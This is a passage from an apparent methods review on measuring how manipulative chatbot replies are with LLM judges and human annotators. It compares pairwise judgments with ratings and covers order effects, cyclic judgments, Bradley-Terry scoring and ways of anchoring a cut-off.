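The other two models that Licht and colleagues trained did worse on grandstanding, reaching 0.62 and 0.60 with 2,000 pairs. Training DeBERTa on numerical scores took more data than training it on pairs. However, the scores from a model trained on pairs have an arbitrary zero, so they don't show which texts are above a cut-off.

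### Emotion intensity and argument quality

In an earlier experiment, comparing worked much better than rating. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, had GPT-3.5 label the intensity of joy, anger, fear and sadness in tweets. Its best-worst scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with human scores, compared with 0.62 for the best of six rating scales. Pairwise comparison reached 0.77, but was tested on only 200 tweets per emotion.

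The choice of rating scale mattered more than the choice between rating and comparing. A scale from 0 to 10 with a description of every level gave 0.62, while a bare scale from 0 to 1 gave 0.15. Testing only the bare scale would have greatly overstated the advantage of comparing. Showing GPT-3.5 four tweets at once and asking it to rate each one raised the best figure only to 0.66, so seeing other tweets explains little of the remaining gap between rating and comparing.

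The human scores also came from best-worst scaling, and GPT-3.5 judged the same sets of four tweets as the people had. When Bagdon and colleagues switched to news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100, best-worst scaling lost most of its advantage. It did better for three of the six emotions, and rating did better for the other three. When GPT-3.5 labeled all six emotions in one prompt, as the people had, rating did better for five. Each format tended to do best at reproducing labels that people had made in the same format, which makes it harder to choose a format by checking it against existing human labels.

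*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) applied pairwise comparison to argument quality, a construct about as fuzzy as manipulativeness. Twelve open-weight models compared 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics for logic, rhetoric and reasonableness. The Bradley-Terry scores from the best judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from human comparisons. With ties as a third option, the judge agreed with the human annotator on 53% of pairs, compared with 36% for random answers. The reported kappa of 0.493 is inflated, because random answers scored 0.286 on the same measure when they should score about 0.

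Only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so errors in the human labels limited how well any judge could do. The study shows that a model's comparisons can recover part of a human ranking of argument quality. It didn't include ratings, so it doesn't show that ratings would have recovered less.

### Irrelevant changes in tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily a response's style can sway a judge. They recorded which of two chatbot responses to an open-ended question each judge favored. A second model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts. If the judge now favored the rewritten response, they counted a flip.

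About 35% of pairwise judgments flipped, compared with about 9% of judgments based on separate ratings. The rates were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for judges with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Rewording a response in a neutral tone might also flip some judgments, so a neutral rewrite would be a useful control.

In another experiment, the judges had to consider only whether responses followed three formatting instructions that a program could check. When both responses followed all three and differed only in tone, the judges gave them identical ratings 85% to 93% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. A Bradley-Terry model would treat the other comparisons as evidence that one response followed the instructions better.

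Tone was irrelevant to formatting, but it is often part of emotional pressure. "After all I've done, you just leave?" is harsh partly because of its tone, and flattery is a common way to manipulate people. A judge may therefore be right to rank a reply as more manipulative after someone makes it more assertive or flattering. But the judge may rely on tone alone, which could mislead it, because "You need to see a doctor today" is assertive but normally honest, and a gentle reply can hide a fee or play on someone's loneliness. When comparing two replies, a judge may detect a difference in tone more easily than a difference in honesty.

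A researcher could check for this by rewriting replies to change their tone but not what they request, threaten or conceal. People would have to confirm that the rewritten replies are no more manipulative than the originals, because the rewriting procedure can't guarantee this for manipulation.

### What coarse ratings miss

Ratings may flip less often partly because they can't register small changes. Suppose a judge's impressions of two replies are 5.8 and 6.1, and flattery raises the first to 6.3. A comparison would now favor the first reply. On a whole-number scale, both replies would get a 6 before and after the change, so the ratings wouldn't show that flattery had affected the judge.

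*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that one model that judges speech gave recordings the same rating with and without added silence 84% to 86% of the time. When it compared the two versions, it picked the one with added silence only 7% of the time. The pairwise comparisons revealed a strong bias against silence that rarely showed in its ratings.

Coarse ratings also hide differences that matter. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses using both absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons. The rating scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. It gave both responses the same rating in 59.8% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared those responses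 directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, whereas random guessing would have been right about half the time. The benefit of direct comparison was less consistent when the task was to choose the best of four responses.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows that the gap between ratings and direct comparisons can depend heavily on how researchers count ties. Model judges assessed whether chatbots used what they knew about a user appropriately. They rated the better response higher in 63.0% of 403 pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 35.9%. In direct comparisons, they picked the better response 89.0% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, like a guess, ratings score 81.0% and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 8. When the ratings did differ, they favored the better response about 98% of the time, so a researcher who wants to flag only clear cases might prefer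 ratings.

Some ratings that seem too coarse to detect an effect may only reflect a small effect. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steered a model toward particular values. Comparisons detected a shift, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but ratings from 0 to 10 had almost no relationship with the strength of the steering (R² below 0.03). The paper concluded that ratings lacked the resolution to detect the shift. But if two equally large groups of responses have normally distributed scores, a 60% win rate corresponds to an R² of about 0.03, so the two results could describe the same effect.

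Judges can also repeatedly pick the same winner from two responses they rate almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of similarly good responses 50 times in each format. On a ten-point scale, the average ratings within a pair differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In comparisons, the judges departed from their usual answer 13.6% of the time on average. They were clearly responding to something, which could have been style instead of quality.

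Coarseness can't explain all of the difference that Tripathi and colleagues found. They also took responses that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and had judges compare them with responses that broke none. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions. Ratings stayed about as accurate as before, so they reflected real differences between the responses and were little affected by the change in tone. Emotional pressure has no such checklist, so a judge may have less to base its ratings on.

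### Order effects

A judge's answer can also depend on which text it sees first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on every pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger models and reasoning models generally had smaller biases, but recent models can still be affected by order. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory answers on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset when the researchers swapped the order.

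The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. The model consistently chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no bias. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that the same model can have opposite biases on different material. When GPT-5.4 mini gave contradictory answers about which school text was easier to read, it had favored the first text 97% of the time. For student essays, the figure was only 3%. A correction estimated on one dataset could therefore make judgments on another worse.

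The standard remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders and average the answers. This stops either text from benefiting overall, but it can make the gap between them look too small. Suppose D's score is 0.69 higher than C's, and the judge adds 2 to the score of whichever reply comes first:

P(D wins when shown first) = s(0.69 + 2) = 0.94

P(D wins when shown second) = s(0.69 − 2) = 0.21

The average is 0.57, which implies a gap of only 0.30. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging their log-odds gives (2.69 − 1.31) / 2 = 0.69, the correct gap. Otherwise, a researcher can add the order bias to the Bradley-Terry model as an extra unknown and estimate it along with the scores.

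Language model judges often contradict themselves when the order of two texts is swapped, but this harms a ranking less than one would expect from how often it happens, because most contradictions involve texts that are close together. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same answer in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Brocai and Becker recommend checking consistency on pairs that people place far apart, because it predicted ranking accuracy much better than consistency on all pairs. The judges' answers contained practically no cycles, in which A is placed above B, B above C, and C above A.

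Ratings can show order effects, because the prompt has to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, that takes ten prompts per text.

Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders doubles the number of prompts. With ten comparisons per reply, 1,000 replies make 5,000 pairs and need 10,000 prompts, and the judge reads each reply 20 times. Rating each reply once takes 1,000 prompts. For the same amount of reading, a researcher could average 20 ratings per reply, which would reduce both random variation and bunching, so a fair test of the two formats would use these averaged ratings.

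### Evidence from newer models

Ratings from models released in 2026 still depend heavily on the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested 16 rating scales on five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points, shifted a text's rating by about a tenth of the full range on average. With the range divided into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts changed category. Detailed scoring instructions didn't help, but more reasoning helped the open-weight models.

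Toxicity scores were the least stable, especially when the researchers switched between scales with and without negative numbers. A judge might give a harmless comment a 0 both on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is the lowest score, and on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 is the midpoint. Emotional pressure would have the same problem because, like toxicity, it runs from none to a lot rather than between two opposites. Changing the scale could considerably change the share of replies that a judge labels as high-pressure.

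Wording affects comparisons even though they don't have a numerical scale. Yagubyan found that rephrasing the comparison prompt without changing its meaning reversed the usual answer in 25% of the cases tested.

The strongest recent evidence for comparing is about scoring whole chatbots. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliable one judge could be if it had unlimited questions to ask. More questions average out most errors, but not a judge's tendency to favor particular chatbots that other judges don't favor. The highest possible reliability is therefore

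ceiling = chatbot variance / (chatbot variance + variance from judges' differing favorites)

This ratio was 0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986 for comparisons in both orders, and between 0.80 and 0.93 for ratings by six current models, depending on the set of questions. The comparison figure comes from only 11 chatbots and four judges, and its 95% interval is 0.93 to 1.00. A bias that all the judges share wouldn't lower the ceiling.

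The order of the answers still mattered in Anand's experiment. The same chatbot's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when its answer came first, and up to 25 points higher in some cases. The typical improvement in the published win rates that Anand collected was 7 points, so a researcher who always showed the new chatbot's answer first could easily mistake the order effect for progress.

The evidence for weighted ratings comes from older models. Licht and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues used judges released in 2024, and Bagdon and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5. No study appears to have repeated these tests with the most capable current models. There also appears to be no study in which such a model both rated and compared the same replies for manipulativeness and the results were checked against human judgments. Until such studies exist, a researcher would be wise to try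 both formats on a few hundred human-labeled replies, some labeled by rating and some by comparing.

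## Tests for cyclic judgments

A Bradley-Terry model gives every reply a score even when the judgments form a cycle, although no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. But only some cycles mean that the construct can't be represented on a single scale.

### Noise and shifting criteria

Many cycles are just noise. Suppose Bradley-Terry is exactly right about the earlier example, so that D beats C with probability 2/3, C beats B with probability 2/3 and D beats B with probability 4/5. If a researcher collects one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is

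2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 0.18

Three equally intense replies would form a cycle 25% of the time, and three replies spaced 3 logits apart would do so only 0.4% of the time. The two terms in the sum are the probabilities of the two directions a cycle can take, and under Bradley-Terry they are always equal. If repeated comparisons of the same three replies produce cycles that mostly run one way, noise does not explain the imbalance.

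A single annotator can also produce a cycle by switching criteria between pairs. Suppose an annotator picks the harsher reply as more manipulative, but picks the more covert one when neither is clearly harsher. Replies B, C and D get slightly harsher and less covert in that order. The annotator picks B over C and C over D, because the replies in each pair are about equally harsh and the first is more covert. But D is clearly harsher than B, so the annotator picks D over B. This annotator will produce the same cycle every time they compare the three replies.

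### A cycle among consistent annotators

Majorities can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three replies try to keep a user in the chat, one through guilt, one through urgency and one through flattery, and three annotators rank them:

| Annotator | Most manipulative | Middle | Least manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guilt | Urgency | Flattery |
| 2 | Urgency | Flattery | Guilt |
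| 3 | Flattery | Guilt | Urgency |

Annotators 1 and 3 put guilt above urgency, 1 and 2 put urgency above flattery, and 2 and 3 put flattery above guilt. Every majority is 2–1, and together they form a cycle.

Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. This makes the replies look equally manipulative, even though the annotators disagree about what manipulation is.

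The model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, but the annotators split 67–33. Three annotators are too few to distinguish that difference from chance. With 12 annotators divided in the same way, every pair splits 8–4, and the chi-square is 4.0 on one degree of freedom, just past the usual 5% threshold. This test would not detect an even split between annotators who care about secrecy and annotators who care about pressure, because the two replies would tie.

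Majority cycles need a particular pattern of disagreement. If three annotators ranked three replies at random, a cycle would appear only 5.6% of the time. Cycles are easier to find in a large dataset with several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models in pairs, treating performance metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. It found at least one majority cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test. That figure is high partly because the search covered every combination of three metrics and three models.

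### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring consistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. Their method needs one answer for every pair, without ties. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, so for n items

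circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

Suppose an annotator compares all five goodbyes and is consistent except that they put C above D, D above E and E above C. A has no wins, B has one, and C, D and E have three each. Five items form 10 triads, so the number of cyclic triads is 10 − (0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 1.

The coefficient of consistence compares the count with the largest possible one:

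coefficient = 1 − circular triads / maximum

The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. For five items the maximum is 5, which occurs when every item wins twice, so this annotator's coefficient is 0.8.

Random answers make a quarter of the triads circular on average. With five items that is 2.5 triads and a coefficient of 0.5, but with 30 items the average coefficient is only 0.09. A coefficient of 0.5 can therefore reflect guessing or considerable consistency, depending on the number of items. Five items are also too few to show that an annotator isn't guessing, because random answers contain no circular triads 12% of the time, compared with 0.2% for seven items.

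A high coefficient doesn't make a judge reliable or valid. For example, a judge that ranked replies alphabetically would score a perfect 1. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should get priority. A Llama model had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least when they repeated the ranking with a different sample of pairs.

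Researchers should count circular triads for each annotator as well as for the majority. In the guilt, urgency and flattery example, the count is 0 for each annotator and 1 for the majority. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) points out that people can also agree closely while each is inconsistent, as they would if they all switched between harshness and covertness in the same way.

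The count can also miss cases where items don't fit on a single scale. In the simulations of *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test based on triads had limited power to detect these cases. A test that combined the discrepancies from all the comparisons did much better.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Because single answers are noisy, researchers define transitivity by probabilities. Suppose D beats C at least half the time, and C beats B at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that D also beat B at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability that D beats B to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. If the other two are both two-thirds, the weak version requires at least one-half, the strong version requires at least two-thirds, and Bradley-Terry predicts exactly four-fifths.

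To refute a one-dimensional scale, a researcher needs enough answers per pair to show that the probabilities themselves break one of these rules. A few cycles in single answers don't refute it, since answers that fit the scale perfectly can form a cycle 18% of the time.

Near-duplicates can violate strong transitivity. Suppose someone changes reply C to "I'll be so lonely without you", and 95% of people find the new version more intense than the original. Suppose also that D beats the new version 65% of the time and the original 67% of the time. Strong transitivity would require D to beat the original at least 95% of the time. The order is still clear, but no single set of gaps between the replies can explain all three results.

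Violations of strong transitivity seem to be common. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found plenty of evidence for them, but little evidence that people violate weak transitivity. If the same is true of judgments of manipulativeness, the order of Bradley-Terry scores is safer to rely on than the distances between them.

### Cycles in people's choices

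In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles by having participants choose between gambles ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles had similar odds, so someone who ignored small differences in odds would choose the larger prize. Between the two extremes, the same person would notice the odds and choose the safer gamble, the same kind of switch as between covertness and harshness. Tversky concluded that some people systematically violated transitivity. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order.

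One person's order can also vary from one occasion to the next. An annotator who held each of the three orders in the guilt, urgency and flattery table a third of the time would choose guilt over urgency, urgency over flattery and flattery over guilt 67% of the time each. That violates weak transitivity, although the annotator never held a circular order. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used mixtures of this kind to reanalyze earlier experiments. Any consistent order agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so a mixture of consistent orders must satisfy

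P(guilt beats urgency) + P(urgency beats flattery) + P(flattery beats guilt) ≤ 2

The example reaches this limit exactly. If each probability were 78%, the sum would be 2.34, and the annotator would have to hold a circular order at least 34% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences. The same inequality can be used to test whether disagreement among consistent annotators could explain a majority cycle in a group.

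Satisfying the inequality doesn't prove that a person is consistent. Someone who followed the cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the other half would have a sum of 1.5. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the mixture approach, which assumes a fresh random draw for each choice, with an alternative that estimates how often people make errors. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a different model to six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violated weak transitivity. The dispute is therefore unsettled. Even if Tversky's conclusion was right, he designed the gambles to produce cycles, so cycles could still be rare among ordinary chatbot replies.

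In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 open-weight language models and found substantial violations in many. They used the models' own answer probabilities, so random sampling of answers can't explain the violations.

### Cycles in model judges' answers

Published rates of inconsistency for model judges range from 0% to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' responses to each of 805 instructions. They averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They also repeated the analysis without this tie band, so that almost all the remaining inconsistencies were strict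 cycles.

| Judge | Chatbots compared | Inconsistent, with tie band | Inconsistent, without tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Similar in quality | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Far apart in quality | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Similar in quality | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the inconsistency therefore involves ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose mainly by position, so averaging the two orders often produced a tie.

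For the similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winners in both orders on 217 instructions. Only one of these showed an inconsistency, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's hidden criteria can produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for this. They found no strict cycles when they ranked 20 chatbots by averaging over all the instructions.

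Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, reported that for Llama-3.1-70B, 15.22% of sets of five responses had at least one inconsistent triad. Each set contains 10 triads, so if the inconsistencies were spread independently, fewer than 2% of triads would be inconsistent. According to Brocai and Becker's review of this work, 85% to 90% of violations involve ties.

In their experiments, Brocai and Becker found that 3.6% to 29.3% of triads were inconsistent, depending on the judge and the texts, but the rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge. In most of the inconsistent triads, the judge tied two neighboring pairs but picked a winner between the outer two. This need not be a mistake, because such replies can still fit on a line if the judge can't detect small differences. For example, a judge that can't detect gaps below 1 logit should tie B with C and C with D when each pair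 is less than 1 logit apart, but still put D above B when the gap between those two is larger than that.

Some measures exaggerate the effect of such ties. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. Its measure treats a tie as a link in both directions and counts every response in a loop. By that measure, a judge that tied adjacent responses but ordered every other pair correctly would be 100% non-transitive.

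Cycles also seem more common when they are counted by whole set rather than by triad. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular, yet 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so one cycle in a document is unremarkable. But for one document, 30.4% of a judge's triads were circular, more than random guessing would produce on average. A rate that high is a good reason to have a person check the document.

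Pokharel and colleagues argue that model judges depart from Bradley-Terry because their rate of circular triads stays constant as the number of items grows. In their simulation of Bradley-Terry, the rate falls toward zero because each new item extends the scale, so the items in most triads end up far apart. But their test on real data used random subsets of a fixed collection. A random subset of any size has the same expected rate as the whole collection, so the constant rate isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry.

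None of these studies asked about manipulativeness, where judges might have more reason to switch criteria than when they compare general quality.

### Reducing cycles, or modeling them

The remedy for a cycle depends on its cause. Repeating the comparisons reduces cycles caused by noise. For B, C and D, one answer per pair produces a cycle 18% of the time, a majority of three answers 12% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 1% of the time. The repeated answers should come from different annotators. Repetition won't remove a cycle that comes from switching criteria or from a majority like the one in the guilt, urgency and flattery example, and may make it clearer.

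Allowing ties spares people from guessing on close pairs, but it creates more ways to be inconsistent. Without ties, two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are inconsistent. With ties, 14 of 27 are, so random answers would be inconsistent 52% of the time instead of 25%. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a tie option and had it reason before answering, the number of inconsistent instructions rose from 47 to 92 without the tie band, but fell from 153 to 144 with it. A researcher who allows ties should report strict cycles separately.

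Researchers can use a model judge's probabilities to break ties. Suppose a judge gives D 80% and C 15% when D comes first, but D 40% and C 55% when C comes first. The winners differ, so the usual method records a tie. Wang and colleagues instead add the probabilities from the two orders, which gives D 1.20 and C 0.70, so D wins. This cut Llama-3.1-70B's inconsistency rate from 15.22% to 4.40%. Accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Their accuracy measure counted a tie as an error whenever the reference named a winner.

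Deleting or reversing the answers that cause cycles is riskier. Gupta and Kumar found that reversing the fewest answers needed to remove all cycles didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings. Yu and colleagues removed about 20% of a judge's training data to eliminate cycles, and agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which also filters out cycles, acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences when the intransitivity is genuine. In the guilt example, removing the cycle would mean overruling one of the majorities for no good reason.

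Splitting the construct into parts is better suited to a disagreement about its meaning. Annotators could judge guilt, urgency and flattery separately, and the researcher could combine the scores with published weights. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, but a majority vote among the parts can, as in *Beyond Arrow*. Judgments of each part can also be inconsistent. When Wang and colleagues had judges compare responses separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness, 17% to 20% of triads were inconsistent under the usual method. Contro and colleagues' annotators also agreed less about specific tactics than about manipulation in general.

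Some models keep the cycles and measure them. The Hodge decomposition, which Pokharel and colleagues describe, separates the part of the data that fits a single ranking from the part that is cyclic. Suppose D beats C, C beats B and D beats B by 10–5 each. The log-odds are 0.69 for every pair, but if the items had scores on a single scale, the D–C and C–B gaps would add up to a D–B gap of 1.39. The decomposition spreads the discrepancy of 0.69 evenly over the three pairs. This leaves score gaps of 0.46 for D–C, 0.46 for C–B and 0.92 for D–B, plus a cyclic part of 0.23 per pair. So the data can be partly cyclic even when D clearly comes first. In the guilt example, all the score gaps are 0 and the cyclic part is 0.69 per pair.

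The drawback of a full decomposition is that it needs a lot of data. Five replies have four score gaps and six independent cyclic terms, while 1,000 replies have 999 gaps and 498,501 cyclic terms. If comparisons are sparse, most of what the model found would be noise. A full decomposition is therefore practical mainly for a small set of replies that the researcher suspects will divide annotators. For larger sets, a few separate rankings require far fewer parameters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports that approach for language models' choices.

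### Why ratings never show a cycle

Absolute ratings can't form a cycle, because any three numbers can be put in order. That doesn't remove the conflict behind the cycle. Suppose the three annotators give their most manipulative reply a 6, the middle one a 4 and the least manipulative one a 2:

| Annotator | Guilt | Urgency | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
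| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averages are identical, as are the Bradley-Terry scores. Under Contro and colleagues' cut-off of 4, all three replies would count as manipulative. The spread of the ratings shows that the annotators disagree, but careless annotators could produce the same spread. If the researcher keeps each annotator's ratings and converts them into comparisons, the three 2–1 majorities and their cycle reappear.

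## What relative scores leave out, and how studies restore it

Suppose two teams each compare three chatbot goodbyes for emotional pressure, judging every pair 15 times. One team gets a harmless batch and the other a coercive one.

| Wins out of 30 | Score | Harmless batch | Coercive batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.39 | "Good night, talk tomorrow?" | "Leave and I'll post your photos" |
| 15 | 0.69 | "Good night, sleep well" | "Leave and I'll tell your wife" |
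| 8 | 0 | "Good night" | "You ruin everyone who loves you" |

In both batches, the answers for each pair split exactly as they did for D, C and B in the earlier example. A Bradley-Terry model uses only these counts, so it gives the threats the same scores as the pleasantries.

### Questions the scores can't answer

A reply counts as manipulative if its score is above some cut-off, t. The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so the comparisons contain no information about t. If t is above 1.39, none of the three replies is manipulative. One is if t is between 0.69 and 1.39, two are if it is between 0 and 0.69, and all three are if it is below 0. The counts fit all four possibilities equally well, so the researcher can't tell whether any reply is manipulative, or what share of them is. Flagging every reply with an above-average score doesn't help, because that rule flags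 roughly half of any large batch, whether the replies are harmless or coercive.

Comparing an old chatbot's replies with a new one's shows which chatbot is less manipulative, but not what share of its replies are manipulative. Suppose each chatbot's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the new chatbot's average is 1 lower. If the cut-off for calling a reply manipulative is the old chatbot's average, the share of manipulative replies has fallen from 50% to 16%. If the cut-off is 3 below that average, the share has fallen only from 99.9% to 98%. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but the developer has achieved much only in the first.

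If annotators compare each chatbot's replies only with other replies from the same chatbot, the researcher can't even tell which chatbot is milder. Jayasinghe and colleagues make each batch's scores add up to 0. Under that convention, both chatbots average 0, whatever their replies are like.

Even the size of a gap between two scores is ambiguous, because noisier judgments shrink it. If the gap between two chatbots halves from one year to the next, a developer can't tell whether the chatbots became more alike or the annotators became less careful.

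### Shared anchors and neutral references

The simplest fix is to include some of the same replies, called anchor items, in every batch. Suppose reply C ("I'll be lonely without you") scores −0.5 in the old chatbot's batch and 1.2 in the new one's, and each chatbot's own replies average 0. The old chatbot's average reply is then 0.5 above C and the new chatbot's is 1.2 below it, so the new chatbot is milder by 1.7.

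Relying on one anchor is risky because any error in its score shifts the whole batch. If C's score has a standard error of 0.5 in each batch, the 1.7 has a standard error of about 0.7, no matter how many other replies the batches contain. Six equally precise anchors would reduce that error to about 0.3.

Two anchors of different intensity can also fix the unit. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, give a formula for survey answers that works for comparison scores too:

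position = (score − low anchor's score) / (high anchor's score − low anchor's score)

With B as the low anchor and D as the high one, C's position is 0.69 / 1.39 = 0.5. If more careful annotators double all the gaps, C's position is still 1.39 / 2.77 = 0.5. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change it either. The anchors must be far apart, because dividing by a small gap magnifies errors.

Anchors chosen only to connect batches don't show whether anything is manipulative. A researcher who wants a more meaningful zero can use a neutral reply, such as "Good night", as the reference. Scores then measure how much more pressure a reply exerts than a plain goodbye. But the comparisons are lopsided. If D's true score is 4, it beats "Good night" 98% of the time, and 30 comparisons will more often than not produce 30 wins and an infinite estimate of D's score. Connecting D to "Good night" through milder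 replies avoids this. Also, more pressure than a plain goodbye isn't necessarily too much pressure. For example, "Already? We were having fun" could score well above 0 without bothering anyone.

### Adding a yes-or-no question

To locate the cut-off itself, a researcher has to ask about it. After choosing between C and D, the annotator can answer a second question about each reply: is it manipulative, yes or no? If these answers follow the same scale as the comparisons, and s is again the logistic function,

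P(yes to reply i) = s(z_i − t)

Suppose half the annotators call C manipulative. Then s(z_C − t) = 0.5, so z_C − t = 0 and the cut-off t equals C's score, 0.69. D is above the cut-off and B is below it.

The formula also predicts that 67% of annotators will say yes to D and 33% to B, which the researcher can check. If the actual figures are 60% and 40%, the cut-off is still 0.69, but the share of yes answers rises less steeply with the score, as it would if annotators had different personal cut-offs. The researcher can allow for this by multiplying z_i − t by a slope, here about 0.58.

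The cut-off is a single number, so locating it takes far fewer answers than scoring the replies, but ten are too few. If 5 of 10 annotators say yes to C, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, which puts the cut-off between −0.8 and 2.2, a range that includes all three replies. With 50 yeses out of 100, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 1.1.

Half the annotators object to a reply at the 0.69 cut-off. A developer may prefer to flag any reply that at least a quarter of annotators object to. That cut-off is z = −0.41, where s(z − 0.69) = 0.25, and all three replies are above it. The data can be used to find both cut-offs, but someone has to choose which one to use.

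Counting the replies above the cut-off can still give the wrong percentage, because the estimated scores contain errors. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the cut-off is 2 above their average, so that 2.3% of replies exceed it. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 spread the estimates out, so 5.1% of them exceed the cut-off. A Bayesian prior that matches the true distribution pulls the estimates toward the average, so only 0.7% exceed it. The researcher can get the right percentage by calculating each reply's probability of being above the cut-off and averaging these probabilities.

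### Anchored best-worst scaling

Market researchers ran into the same problem with best-worst scaling. Lattery (2010) points out in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold* that someone who finds every feature of a product important can get the same scores as someone who finds none important.

Jordan Louviere, who invented best-worst scaling, suggested asking after each set of four whether all, some, or none of the items are important. For chatbot replies, "manipulative" would replace "important". The analysis treats the cut-off as an extra item with a score of 0. "All" means that every item in the set ranks above the cut-off, and "none" means that every item ranks below it. "Some" means that the item picked as most ranks above the cut-off and the item picked as least ranks below it.

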